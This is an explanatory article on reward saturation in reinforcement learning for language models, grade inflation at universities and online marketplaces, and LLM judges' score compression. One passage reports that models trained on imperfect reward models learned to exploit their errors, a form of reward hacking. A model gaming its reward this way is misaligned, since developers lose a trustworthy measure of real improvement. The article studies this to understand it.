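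By the same arithmetic, a lone pass among seven failures gets +2.65. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a rollout that answered a geometry problem with only the number 40, which was correct, so the verifier rewarded an answer with no reasoning. The same study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. Training on problems that the model could already solve usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. Training on ten problems that it had failed eight times out of eight gave erratic results, and some of them left it worse than before. In larger runs, easy problems (excluding those with no failures) gave stable gains, though smaller than those from medium problems. This agrees with the mathematics and suggests that nearly solved prompts are more often weak than harmful as training material.

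### What still moves the model when every reward ties

When all the rewards in a group are equal (a zero-variance group), the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from the frozen reference model, can still pull it back. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* used 512 rollouts per problem to select a zero-variance subset of the mathematics data set MATH, and reports that the KL penalty dominated the updates on that subset.

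This pull can undo earlier learning. If the reference model fails more often than the current one, moving towards it may lower the pass rate until failures reappear and the reward counteracts the pull. Mroueh showed that training with this penalty can settle at a pass rate above the reference model's. Ghosh and colleagues build on this result and assume that the rate is also below 1. Developers who leave out the penalty avoid the pull, and an all-pass group then contributes nothing to the update.

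The exact zero comes from comparing each rollout with its own group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a fixed reference point instead, so every failure gets the same negative advantage even if the whole group fails. It proves that, on average, the updates from all-fail groups raise the chance that at least one of *G* attempts succeeds.

The same algebra applies to all-pass groups. If every pass gets a fixed advantage *c*, the average update from an all-pass group is $c\,g_+$, which equals $c(1-p)(g_+ - g_-)$. At a pass rate of 0.97 and with *c* = 1, the weight on $g_+ - g_-$ is 0.03, about the same as in the true gradient. But each all-pass group makes its own eight answers more likely regardless of quality, and the useful direction appears only when the updates are averaged over very many groups. Subtracting the group's average reward removes much of this noise. A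 developer who skips this subtraction gets an update from every all-pass group, but hardly any more signal per rollout.

### Graded scores can turn noise into a full-sized update

Exact ties are less common with a reward model or an LLM judge, but there is often the opposite danger, that small score differences produce large advantages. Suppose a judge gives four answers 8.9, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1 out of 10. The average is 9.0 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so GRPO turns the scores into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 3, 6, 6 and 9 give exactly the same advantages. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages don't show whether the judge found one answer terrible and another excellent or barely distinguished the four.

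Suppose the judge's scores for the same answer vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between 8.9 and 9.1 may then be due to chance. When the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, about 99 percent of the variance in the scores reflects quality. That share drops to 50 percent when the standard deviation of true quality is 0.1, and to 8 percent when it is 0.03. GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, so the advantages stay the same size in all three cases.

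Random errors tend to cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. If the judge gives longer answers an extra 0.1 points, this hardly matters while the answers differ in quality by a point or more. Once they are equally good, though, training reinforces the longer ones.

Without the division, the advantages are −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1, thirty times smaller than for scores of 3, 6, 6 and 9. Trivial differences then have little effect on the model, but it also learns very little from the gap between 8.9 and 9.1 if that gap is real. Whether to divide depends on how reliable small gaps are, which a developer can't tell from the four scores alone. The developer can estimate this by having the judge grade the same answers several times, although repeated grading won't reveal a bias that is the same every time. Another option is to rank the answers in a group against one another, but like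 the division, ranking forces a difference between answers that may be equally good.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A language model can learn slowly from a reward model even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and tests it in training. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then train a language model to raise its scores. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, which the paper calls the ground truth reward.

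They define *accuracy* as the share of pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the same order as the ground truth. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores are for answers that the language model is likely to give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

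The variance of a pass/fail reward is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an answer passes. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. If one reward model scores three equally likely answers 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both are equally accurate, but the second model's scores have 1,600 times the variance.

Their main theorem concerns the time *t* that training needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount. If *V* is the reward variance for the untrained model, averaged over the training prompts, then

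$$t \ge \frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

The bound holds for the ground truth reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the proxy is. The factor *C* depends on the size of the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Low reward variance makes the gradient small, so the objective is nearly flat around the starting point. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient doesn't grow quickly once training begins and the model stays in the flat region for longer.

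The minimum time grows slowly as variance falls because it scales with the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value raises the minimum time tenfold, and raising the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.97 only doubles it. The theorem proves that training must become slow as variance approaches zero, but the bound is too loose to predict how long an actual run will take.

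A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce, so the ground truth reward can rise arbitrarily slowly. The other gives a high score to one good answer and ranks almost everything else wrongly, yet the ground truth reward rises quickly because the language model learns to give that answer. The theorem proves that such reward models exist, not that they are common. Accuracy still matters in best-of-*N* sampling, where a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, because only the order of the scores matters.

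A third theorem shows that the best reward model for training depends on the language model being trained. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A language model that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model, but will get nearly constant scores from the second. For another language model, the reverse can be true.

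To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement so that they could compute the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and used them to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the ground truth scores by 0.001 for half of the prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave it low variance. On a common scale, its variance was 0.111, while the five trained reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Those five ranked between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly.

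Training with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training data), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the ground truth reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256. Later, the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, because the language model learned to exploit their errors.

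After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward. Accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in ground truth reward. These figures come from six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be both accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. In four repetitions with the smaller Pythia-1B, under varying conditions, the correlation between variance and the gain in the training reward stayed between 0.66 and 0.94, but the correlation with the gain in ground truth reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The experiments therefore support the claim that variance speeds up progress on whatever reward the developer uses, but are much weaker evidence that it predicts real improvement.

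Razin and colleagues built the sixth reward model by shrinking the scores for half of the prompts, so those prompts contribute almost nothing to the training update while the rest are unaffected. The experiment is therefore closer to training on a data set in which half of the prompts have saturated than to training with uniformly compressed scores. They report similar trends with other proportions and scaling factors.

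Another set of experiments used four publicly available reward models to train six language models. The table gives the average gain in ground truth reward over three runs, with the highest in each row in bold. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers first trained the model on example answers, and "Instruct" marks versions that the developer had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model being trained | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
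|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

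The best teacher changes from row to row, although some margins, including those in the first and last rows, are within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six language models and the lowest accuracy on their own answers. It produced the largest gains in its own score but was never the best teacher when measured by the ground truth.

The measurements also show a form of saturation. The four reward models' scores varied less for answers from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B (variances of 0.26 to 0.34) than for answers from the fine-tuned version (0.50 to 0.64). The Instruct version, which had been trained more thoroughly, also made smaller gains. The two versions differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that low variance caused the smaller gains.

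### What the theory leaves out

The theorems of Razin and colleagues describe training on the raw reward with exact gradients and very small steps. GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the spread of a prompt's scores, which cancels any rescaling of them. If a reward model multiplied all its scores for a prompt by 0.001, the GRPO advantages would stay almost the same. With two answers per prompt, the number Razin and colleagues sampled, GRPO turns any gap, however small, into the same pair of equal and opposite advantages, so the main problem with compressed scores is noise. Razin and colleagues repeated part of their comparison of public reward models with GRPO, and the best reward model again varied, but they tested the low-variance reward model only with RLOO. Their main result therefore applies most directly to methods that don't divide by the spread.

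Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't solve the problem for other methods either. Razin and colleagues point out that it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. Many training runs, including theirs, use the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient. Adam partly compensates when all gradients shrink together, but it can't make a saturated prompt count for more relative to the others in its batch.

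The second and third theorems also assume a *tabular* model, which has a separate parameter for every answer to every prompt, so training on one prompt has no effect on any other. Real language models share their parameters across prompts, so training on hard algebra may remove the last failures on easy algebra, but it may also introduce new ones. The weight *p*(1 − *p*) also describes only how much a prompt's own pass rate can improve. A rare failure on an easy prompt could expose a weakness that causes many failures elsewhere, and correcting it would then help more than the weight indicates. The direction $(g_+ - g_-)$ may also grow or shrink as the kinds of remaining failures change, which no formula based on the pass rate alone can capture. Experiments are needed to measure how much is left to learn from such failures.

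Methods with a learned baseline do not calculate advantages from the group's rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO, trains an additional network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. In its simplest form, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that point. If the network predicts 0.97 at the start of an answer that passes, the first token gets +0.03, even if every other rollout also passes. If the model then makes a mistake that lowers the prediction to 0.6, but recovers, the first token of the recovery gets +0.4. A group in which every answer passes can therefore still teach the model which steps rescued an answer, if the predictions are good. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that training and maintaining the additional network can add substantially to the computation required, which GRPO avoids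 by using the group average.

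## Grade inflation among students, sellers and workers

The calculations so far treat the pass rate as fixed. In human grading systems it often rises over the years, and universities and online marketplaces have kept records long enough to show why. Some have also tried to reverse the rise, with mixed results.

### How Harvard's grades bunched at the top

The share of A's among grades at Harvard College rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025, according to the college's dean of undergraduate education (Claybaugh 2025, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*). Under Harvard's rules, an A is for work of "extraordinary distinction".

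Some of the rise in grades may reflect better work, since students said they spent 6.30 hours outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But nearly all the faculty Claybaugh's office consulted thought grades no longer matched the quality of the work. In a survey of 680 seniors described in EdexLive's *85% of Harvard seniors report GPAs above 3.65*, nearly 48 percent said they had received a higher grade than they deserved in at least one course.

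In 2025, the cutoff for Harvard's highest honours was a grade point average of 3.989, where an A counts as 4.0. Harvard's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), written by a faculty committee, argues that small differences near 4.0 reflect random noise more than performance. According to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026), more than 50 members of one graduating class had perfect averages. Sarath Sanga, a law professor who served on a similar committee at Yale, told the Boston broadcaster GBH that grades there essentially identify only the bottom of the class.

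People who need to rank students now use evidence other than grades. Claybaugh found that some of Harvard's prize committees rely on confidential letters, and others on their own sense of which courses are demanding. Medical and law school deans told the Harvard committee that they now rely on admission tests more than they would like. GPA still has some connection with outcomes. Graduates hired by six top finance and consulting firms had a median GPA of 3.89, against 3.82 for those hired elsewhere, though this doesn't show that the firms chose them for their grades.

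### Why each grader gains from leniency

Professors compete for students because, as Claybaugh explains, a popular course brings teaching work for graduate students and may help a department get new posts. A professor who grades strictly risks losing those benefits. Giving one more A does almost no damage to the meaning of an A, and everyone shares that damage, so each professor has a reason to be lenient even if all of them would prefer stricter grading.

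Chan, Li and Suen (2007) show in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* that something similar can happen between a school and employers, even when the employers know the school may be inflating its grades. In a simplified version of their argument, a college has 100 graduates a year, of whom 60 are good in a strong year and 30 are good in an ordinary year. Employers can see how many A's the college gives but not which kind of year it was.

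If employers trusted the grades, the college could give 60 A's in an ordinary year and pass off 30 mediocre graduates as good. But employers anticipate this. If ordinary and strong years are equally common and the college always gives 60 A's, 90 of every 120 A's go to good graduates, so employers treat an A as a 75 percent chance of a good one. The college still gains by inflating in an ordinary year, because it gets credit for 45 good graduates (75 percent of 60) instead of the 30 it would get with honest grading. It loses the same amount in a strong year, when it gets credit for 45 instead of 60. Over the two years it gains nothing, and employers have put 30 mediocre people in jobs meant for good ones. The college would do better if it could commit to honest grading, but it can't make that promise believable.

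Chan and colleagues also find that grade inflation at one school makes it easier for another to inflate its grades. In *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, Yang and Yip (2003) reach a similar result by treating inflation as free riding, because each university ignores how its own grading affects the average quality of students with good grades.

Boleslavsky and Cotton argue on VoxEU that the result need not be harmful, because schools free to grade strategically have more reason to invest in teaching, which can leave employers better off than fully informative grades would. These models are all theoretical and don't measure how much of the rise in Harvard's grades comes from competition. Claybaugh lists other causes, including leniency during the pandemic and a move from exams to frequent small assignments, which some professors found better at rewarding effort than at measuring performance.

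Leniency may hurt students too. The Badger Institute, a think tank, reports in *New study* that high-school teachers who inflated grades hurt their students' later prospects and earnings. It describes research co-authored by the economist Denning, which covers hundreds of thousands of students in Los Angeles, along with public high schools in Maryland. In Los Angeles the average GPA rose from 2.25 to 2.45 between 2004 and 2013, and test scores did not keep pace. Denning and his co-authors distinguish raising grades in general from turning fails into passes, because the two change different incentives. They didn't study universities, where the students and the consequences of a low grade are different.

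### What happened when two colleges set limits

In autumn 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, adopted a rule that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, a B+. The sciences and economics already graded below that level, so only the other departments had to change.

Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used this difference to estimate the rule's effect. They took the change in grades in the departments that had been above the limit and subtracted the change in the other departments over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed grades equally in both groups, such as a stronger intake of students. The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed grades in only one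 group.

An analysis of 104,454 grades from 1998 to 2008 found that the rule lowered grades by about 0.17 points, or a sixth of a letter grade. Controlling for differences between students, departments and semesters hardly changed the estimate. Students in the affected departments became about 14 percentage points less likely to get a straight A, and there was little sign that professors gave more very low grades. The rule therefore spread grades out at the top, but the estimates don't show whether the new grades predicted anything better than the old ones had.

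Grades fell unevenly, by 0.36 points for Black students and 0.33 points for students with the lowest scores on a quantitative reasoning test. Butcher and colleagues suggest that bunching had hidden existing gaps, since students whose work barely earned an A− lose the most when professors start using lower grades. Harvard's committee expects no disproportionate harm to students from poorly funded high schools because their GPAs are not significantly lower now, but similar GPAs are weak evidence that there is no gap when most grades are A's.

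The affected departments at Wellesley lost enrolments and majors relative to the others, and students appear to have given their professors lower ratings. In Harvard's data, grades appear to do little to predict a professor's ratings, but those data compare different courses, and strictly graded courses may attract students who like them, which would hide the effect of a change in grading. From spring 2006, average grades in Wellesley's affected departments rose slightly above the limit.

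Princeton also acted in 2004, setting a target of 35 percent for all A-range grades, including A−, and monitoring it through departmental averages over several years. The Harvard committee thinks this spread responsibility too thinly. Princeton dropped the policy a decade later after critics complained that it hurt students competing for jobs and graduate places, as Global News' *Harvard faculty approves cap on A grades for undergraduate students* reports. The Harvard committee knows of no evidence that graduates of either college did worse, but it cites no study designed to find such an effect. In February 2026 Princeton decided to keep its current policy, although A-range grades were rising again.

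### Harvard's cap and percentile ranks

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit the A's in each course to 20 percent of its undergraduates plus four, starting in autumn 2027 (Harvard's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). A class of 10 can have six A's and a class of 100 can have 24. The committee behind the rule expects about 34 percent of all grades to be A's. The rule limits A's because they are meant to distinguish some students from the rest of the class. It doesn't limit A−, which is meant to show full mastery of the subject, because the committee thinks everyone in a class can achieve that.

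Harvard's rule caps the number of A's. Wellesley limited the average grade instead, so a professor could offset an extra A by lowering another student's grade. Harvard's committee also considered adding an A+ above the A, but feared that the new grade would become inflated too. Courses can opt out of the cap only by grading students as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

Pass/fail grading may reduce effort. Wellesley later made first-semester courses pass/fail, but professors kept recording letter grades. In *Making the (Letter) Grade*, Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana found that these grades fell by 0.13 points, which they consider consistent with students working less.

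In a separate vote, 498 to 157, Harvard's faculty replaced GPA with *average percentile rank* for internal honours. If a course has *n* students and a student's rank from the bottom is *r*, the percentile rank is

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

Students with the same grade share the average of the ranks they occupy. The value of an A then depends on how many others get one. In a course of 100:

| Grades given | Percentile rank of an A | Percentile rank of an A− |
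|---|---|---|
| 20 A's, 80 A−'s | 90 | 40 |
| 70 A's, 30 A−'s | 65 | 15 |
| 100 A's | 50 | – |

The average percentile in a class is always 50, so a professor can't improve the students' overall standing by grading leniently. Professors can also submit their underlying scores, so that a 99 ranks above a 94 even when both are A's. For the class of 2025, the rankings by GPA and by percentile were similar, with a correlation of about 0.94, but the percentile method broke up the large group tied at the top. The new order isn't necessarily more accurate. The committee notes, when discussing differences between fields, that it has no ground truth to compare the two rankings with.

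Percentile ranks also don't measure how good a class is as a whole. In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the editorial board of The Harvard Crimson objects that Harvard has confused a common standard with a common distribution, which makes little sense in a course that admits only exceptional students. The Teaching Professor's *Why Grade Limits Won’t Solve Grade Inflation* describes a physics class for high achievers in which the lowest score on the first exam was 93 out of 100. Limiting A's to the top fifth of that class would give students different grades for tiny differences in their scores.

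Harvard's *Grading Policy Proposal Questions Summay* (2026) advises that a student with a 97 percent average should not get an A−, and that professors should make coursework hard enough that only exceptional students earn the top scores. Making the work harder is the right remedy if the tasks were too easy, but this may be difficult in a seminar or an orchestra.

Other critics worry about how limits on top grades would affect students' behaviour. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, the classicist Richard Thomas said the cap would breed competition in small classes that depend on collaboration. Higher Ed Dive's *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised against limiting top grades because doing so would tempt students to rely more on AI.

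Grades began to fall before the cap existed. Fox News reported that after Claybaugh urged professors to act, the share of A's dropped from 60.2 percent in the 2024–25 academic year to 53.4 percent in autumn 2025. One semester is too short to show whether the drop will last, and the committee doubts that urging professors works for long, since the first to comply risk losing students to those who don't.

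Claybaugh has since asked professors to follow the cap a year early. Rinard, who teaches a course on happiness, plans a three-hour final and two written exams (*I Voted for the Cap on A's*, 2026). Theatre courses face a harder problem. In 2025–26, 91 percent of undergraduates in Theatre, Dance and Media courses got an A, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026). Peter Simpson, who teaches acting through movement, has added weekly writing and marks for attendance and punctuality. He worries that he may have to give his best performer a B because another student did better on the parts that are easy to measure. His new scale will separate students more clearly, but partly by qualities that have little to do with acting.

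### Online ratings and the signals that survived

Buyers and employers who leave ratings online have a different reason to be generous, because a bad rating can make someone lose their livelihood. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2018), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where employers publicly rate the freelancers they hire. Average scores rose strongly over time, and neither better work nor a changing mix of freelancers could fully explain the rise. They argue that employers dislike giving bad ratings, especially when the ratings do workers more harm. Once most workers have high scores, an ordinary score seriously harms a worker, so employers avoid giving it and the average rises again.

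The marketplace then also asked employers for private feedback. Employers were considerably more candid in private, and their answers predicted a worker's later performance better than the public scores did. The public and private questions were similar, but employers could answer the private one without publicly harming anyone. In an experiment, the marketplace showed some employers a summary of the private feedback on each applicant, and they used it in deciding whom to hire. Employers may become less candid if they learn that their private answers can also keep workers from being hired.

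Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that the average seller on the auction site eBay had more than 99 percent positive feedback. This percentage excludes buyers who give no feedback, and some of them stay silent because they had a bad experience and don't want a dispute. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided the number of positive ratings by the number of all transactions, which didn't require asking buyers anything new. If two sellers each have 100 sales and no negative ratings, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other 50, both score 100 percent on the usual measure but 80 and 50 percent on the new one. Across eBay's sellers, the new measure averaged about 64 percent and varied widely.

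Buyers who purchased from sellers with a higher score on this measure were more likely to come back to eBay. Some buyers leave no feedback simply because they forget, so the measure is a poor guide to any one sale, but such innocent reasons tend to average out over many sales. Nosko and Tadelis also changed eBay's search results for some buyers, as an experiment, to favour sellers with higher scores. Those buyers were more likely to return, which is stronger evidence than the correlation that missing feedback carried information about quality.

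### What carries over to automated graders

The pressure to attract students and avoid bad reviews doesn't apply to a program that checks whether an answer equals 64, so competition will not make it more lenient each year. Developers can also replace the program without a faculty vote. They can run the old and new versions on the same answers to see whether the standard has changed, which Harvard can't easily do with twenty years of coursework.

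A trained grader can learn leniency from the people whose judgements it is trained on. If developers trained a reward model to predict the public ratings of freelancers, it would learn to give almost everyone a top score, since that prediction is usually right. Making its predictions more accurate would only make it reproduce the employers' leniency more closely. Training it on comparisons between freelancers avoids this problem, because an employer who gives two freelancers five stars may still know which one to hire again. People who want to report high scores for their own model may also have an incentive to choose a lenient grader.

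GRPO's advantages are similar to percentile ranks. If a lenient grader adds the same bonus to every answer in a group, the advantages don't change, just as a professor can't raise the class's average percentile. Using rankings as a training reward goes further by forcing the rewards to spread out, which carries the same risk as in the physics class.

Developers can also look for evidence that, like the silence of some eBay buyers, doesn't depend on a grader giving low marks. If software patches all passed their tests, for example, developers could measure the share that programmers later had to undo.

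## How language models used as graders bunch their scores near the top

LLM judges tend to give high marks, even though they have none of the incentives that make professors and online buyers generous, and good and mediocre answers often get equal or nearly equal scores. The harm depends on whether the better answer still scores higher.

### What four studies measured

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts from a public data set. Each prompt comes with two answers, one that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected. The judges saw one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and scored it ten times, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. Preferred answers often averaged more than 8 out of 10, but some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8.

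*Strict agreement* is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *Lenient agreement* also counts ties as correct, so the difference between the two is the share of ties. The table shows the results for four of the judges, in percent.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
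| | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Selene 70B | 1–5 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 6.2 |
| | 1–10 | 56.4 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 |
| | 1–10 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

On the 1–5 scale, Llama scored the answer GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in only half of the pairs. But when it gave the two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 87 percent of the time, so ties hide much of its ability to tell better answers from worse ones. InternLM seems to have very little of that ability, since it agreed with GPT-4 in only 55 percent of the pairs it didn't tie, which is little better than guessing.

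In one study, some language models gave most of their scores near the top of the scale even though half the solutions they graded were wrong. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 research-level mathematics problems, each with one expert solution and nine by language models, of which four were correct and five wrong. Four judges graded the solutions from 1 to 10 under the same instructions. The two GPT-OSS judges, open models from OpenAI, spread their scores across the scale. Scores from the two Qwen judges, especially the larger one, were heavily concentrated near 10.

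*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the choice of a summarisation model at the software company ServiceNow. Eight models summarised 445 contracts, and a judge scored every summary on four qualities, with 1 as the top mark. On hallucination, where a high score means that the summary invents nothing, the best and worst models' averages differed by 0.00225, the same amount a model's average would change if its score on one contract fell from 1 to 0. The gap was 0.025 for understandability, 0.057 for faithfulness and 0.182 for completeness.

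Fahimi and colleagues found similar bunching on three public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents. Five models' average overall scores all lay between 9.00 and 9.55 out of 10, and none averaged below 9.97 on hallucination. The scores may still rank the models correctly despite the small gaps. With 8,565 patents, most random variation averages out, so a gap of 0.3 points could be real. Fahimi and colleagues give no margins of error for these gaps and have no independent ranking of the models to check them against.

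The numbers on the scale matter too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to 2,284 tasks on 13 numerical ranges. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave 78.9 percent of them a 5. Many of these answers probably deserved it, since the tasks included 500 mathematics problems of a kind that strong models usually solve. On open-ended requests, where quality is harder to check, its average score was 97.4 percent of the maximum.

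### Leniency and compression

A lenient judge may still rank answers correctly, but a judge that *compresses* the scale gives answers of different quality nearly the same score. Suppose three answers deserve 4, 6 and 8. Scores of 6, 8 and 10 are too high but keep the answers in order, while scores of 9, 9 and 9 lose the order. Scores of 9.0, 9.2 and 9.4 keep it, but rounding or a little random variation could erase such small differences. Leniency also causes compression when scores reach the top of the scale. If a judge adds four points to each answer on a scale that stops at 10, the scores become 8, 10 and 10.

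Son and colleagues measured how well each judge ranks answers, which a histogram of scores can't show. They used the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50 percent. The larger Qwen judge reached 69.5 percent even though its scores piled up near 10. The two GPT-OSS judges reached 69.0 and 71.4 percent, and the smaller Qwen judge reached 65.8 percent.

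These figures come from 64 gradings of each solution. Averaging the scores produces decimals, which separate solutions that would often tie if the judge scored each once. The larger Qwen judge also ranked a correct solution first on fewer problems than the larger GPT-OSS judge (62.6 percent against 67.2 percent), but the difference is about three of the 70 problems.

Kim and colleagues also tested judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers. GPT-5-mini, the judge that gave so many fives, had an AUC of 0.913. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, reached 0.875, but its score levels were very unstable. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved its score for the same answer by more than a tenth of the range in 88 percent of cases. A developer could therefore use Gemma to sort correct answers from wrong ones, but not to decide whether an answer meets a fixed standard such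 as 80 percent.

A language model that gives only a few different scores can still rank answers well if the answers differ enough. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) asked a language model to score the fluency of 130 English learners from transcripts annotated with statistics about their pauses. The model used only about six different scores, and 27 percent of all pairs of learners tied. Its ranking still correlated at 0.774 with the average rating of about 80 trained people. The learners ranged from elementary to upper intermediate, so six levels captured most of the differences.

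A wide spread, in turn, doesn't prove that a score discriminates. Fahimi and colleagues designed alternative measures, one of which rewards a summary for including main facts and penalises it for including supporting ones:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{main facts kept}}{\text{main facts}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{supporting facts kept}}{\text{supporting facts}}\right)$$

This measure and two similar ones separated the eight models by 0.32 to 0.48 on the contracts. In one example, a summary that kept two of four main facts and one of three supporting facts scored 0.33, while another that kept three main facts and two supporting facts scored 0.25. Some readers would prefer the second summary, and Fahimi and colleagues have not yet compared the measures with people's preferences.

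### Why judges give so many high scores

Girrbach and colleagues think judges are generous because most answers look good in isolation. They suggest that showing two answers together would help, but their experiments score answers one at a time. Uehara cites LCES, a study of essay grading in which Llama-3.1-8B scored essays either singly or by comparing pairs. Its agreement with the known grades was 0.021 when it scored essays singly and 0.633 when it compared pairs, on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This measure falls both when a grader is too lenient and when it ranks essays in the wrong order, so the improvement could come from less leniency, better ranking, or both.

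People can bunch their scores near the top even when they see the alternatives. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 teachers each rated lesson activities from all three AI systems being compared. The average totals were 9.05, 9.55 and 10.05 out of 11, and the statistical evidence for a difference was borderline. In their written comments, however, the teachers strongly preferred the system with the highest average.

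Training on people's preferences may also contribute, because people may prefer a model that praises their work. None of the four judge studies tests this by comparing the same model's grades before and after such training. The Qwen and GPT-OSS judges graded the same solutions under the same instructions, so the difference between their grades suggests that the model matters.

A general reluctance to give low marks can't fully explain why scores bunch near the top. In another test by Fahimi and colleagues, models had to condense several documents into 100 words. Their average overall scores fell from 9.1–9.4 for single documents to 4.2–6.8, and their hallucination scores fell by about five points. According to Fahimi and colleagues, the judge mistook details missing from the short summaries for false claims, and the models had not invented more.

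A scale with few steps makes ties more likely, but a finer scale can put many of the formerly tied pairs in the wrong order. The figures in Girrbach and colleagues' study imply that moving from a 1–5 scale to a 1–10 scale raised the share of pairs in the right order by 9.4 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 8.2 points, averaged over the 12 judges. The finer scale thus broke ties only slightly more accurately than chance. Llama 3 70B did better, with 11.1 points more in the right order and 4.3 more in the wrong order.

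Judges also favour certain numbers. When Kim and colleagues used a range of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases. A 7.0 on that range converts to only 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the judge seemed stricter although the answers were the same. On a range of 1.3 to 2.04, it often gave 2.0, which is close to the top, and the converted scores stayed much closer to those on ordinary scales.

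The language of the instructions also changed how often GPT-5-mini gave the top mark. On the 0.74–1.48 scale, it gave the maximum to 33.9 percent of English answers when its instructions were in English, 21.9 percent when they were in Korean, 14.3 percent when they were in Chinese and 38.7 percent when they were in Japanese. Kim and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

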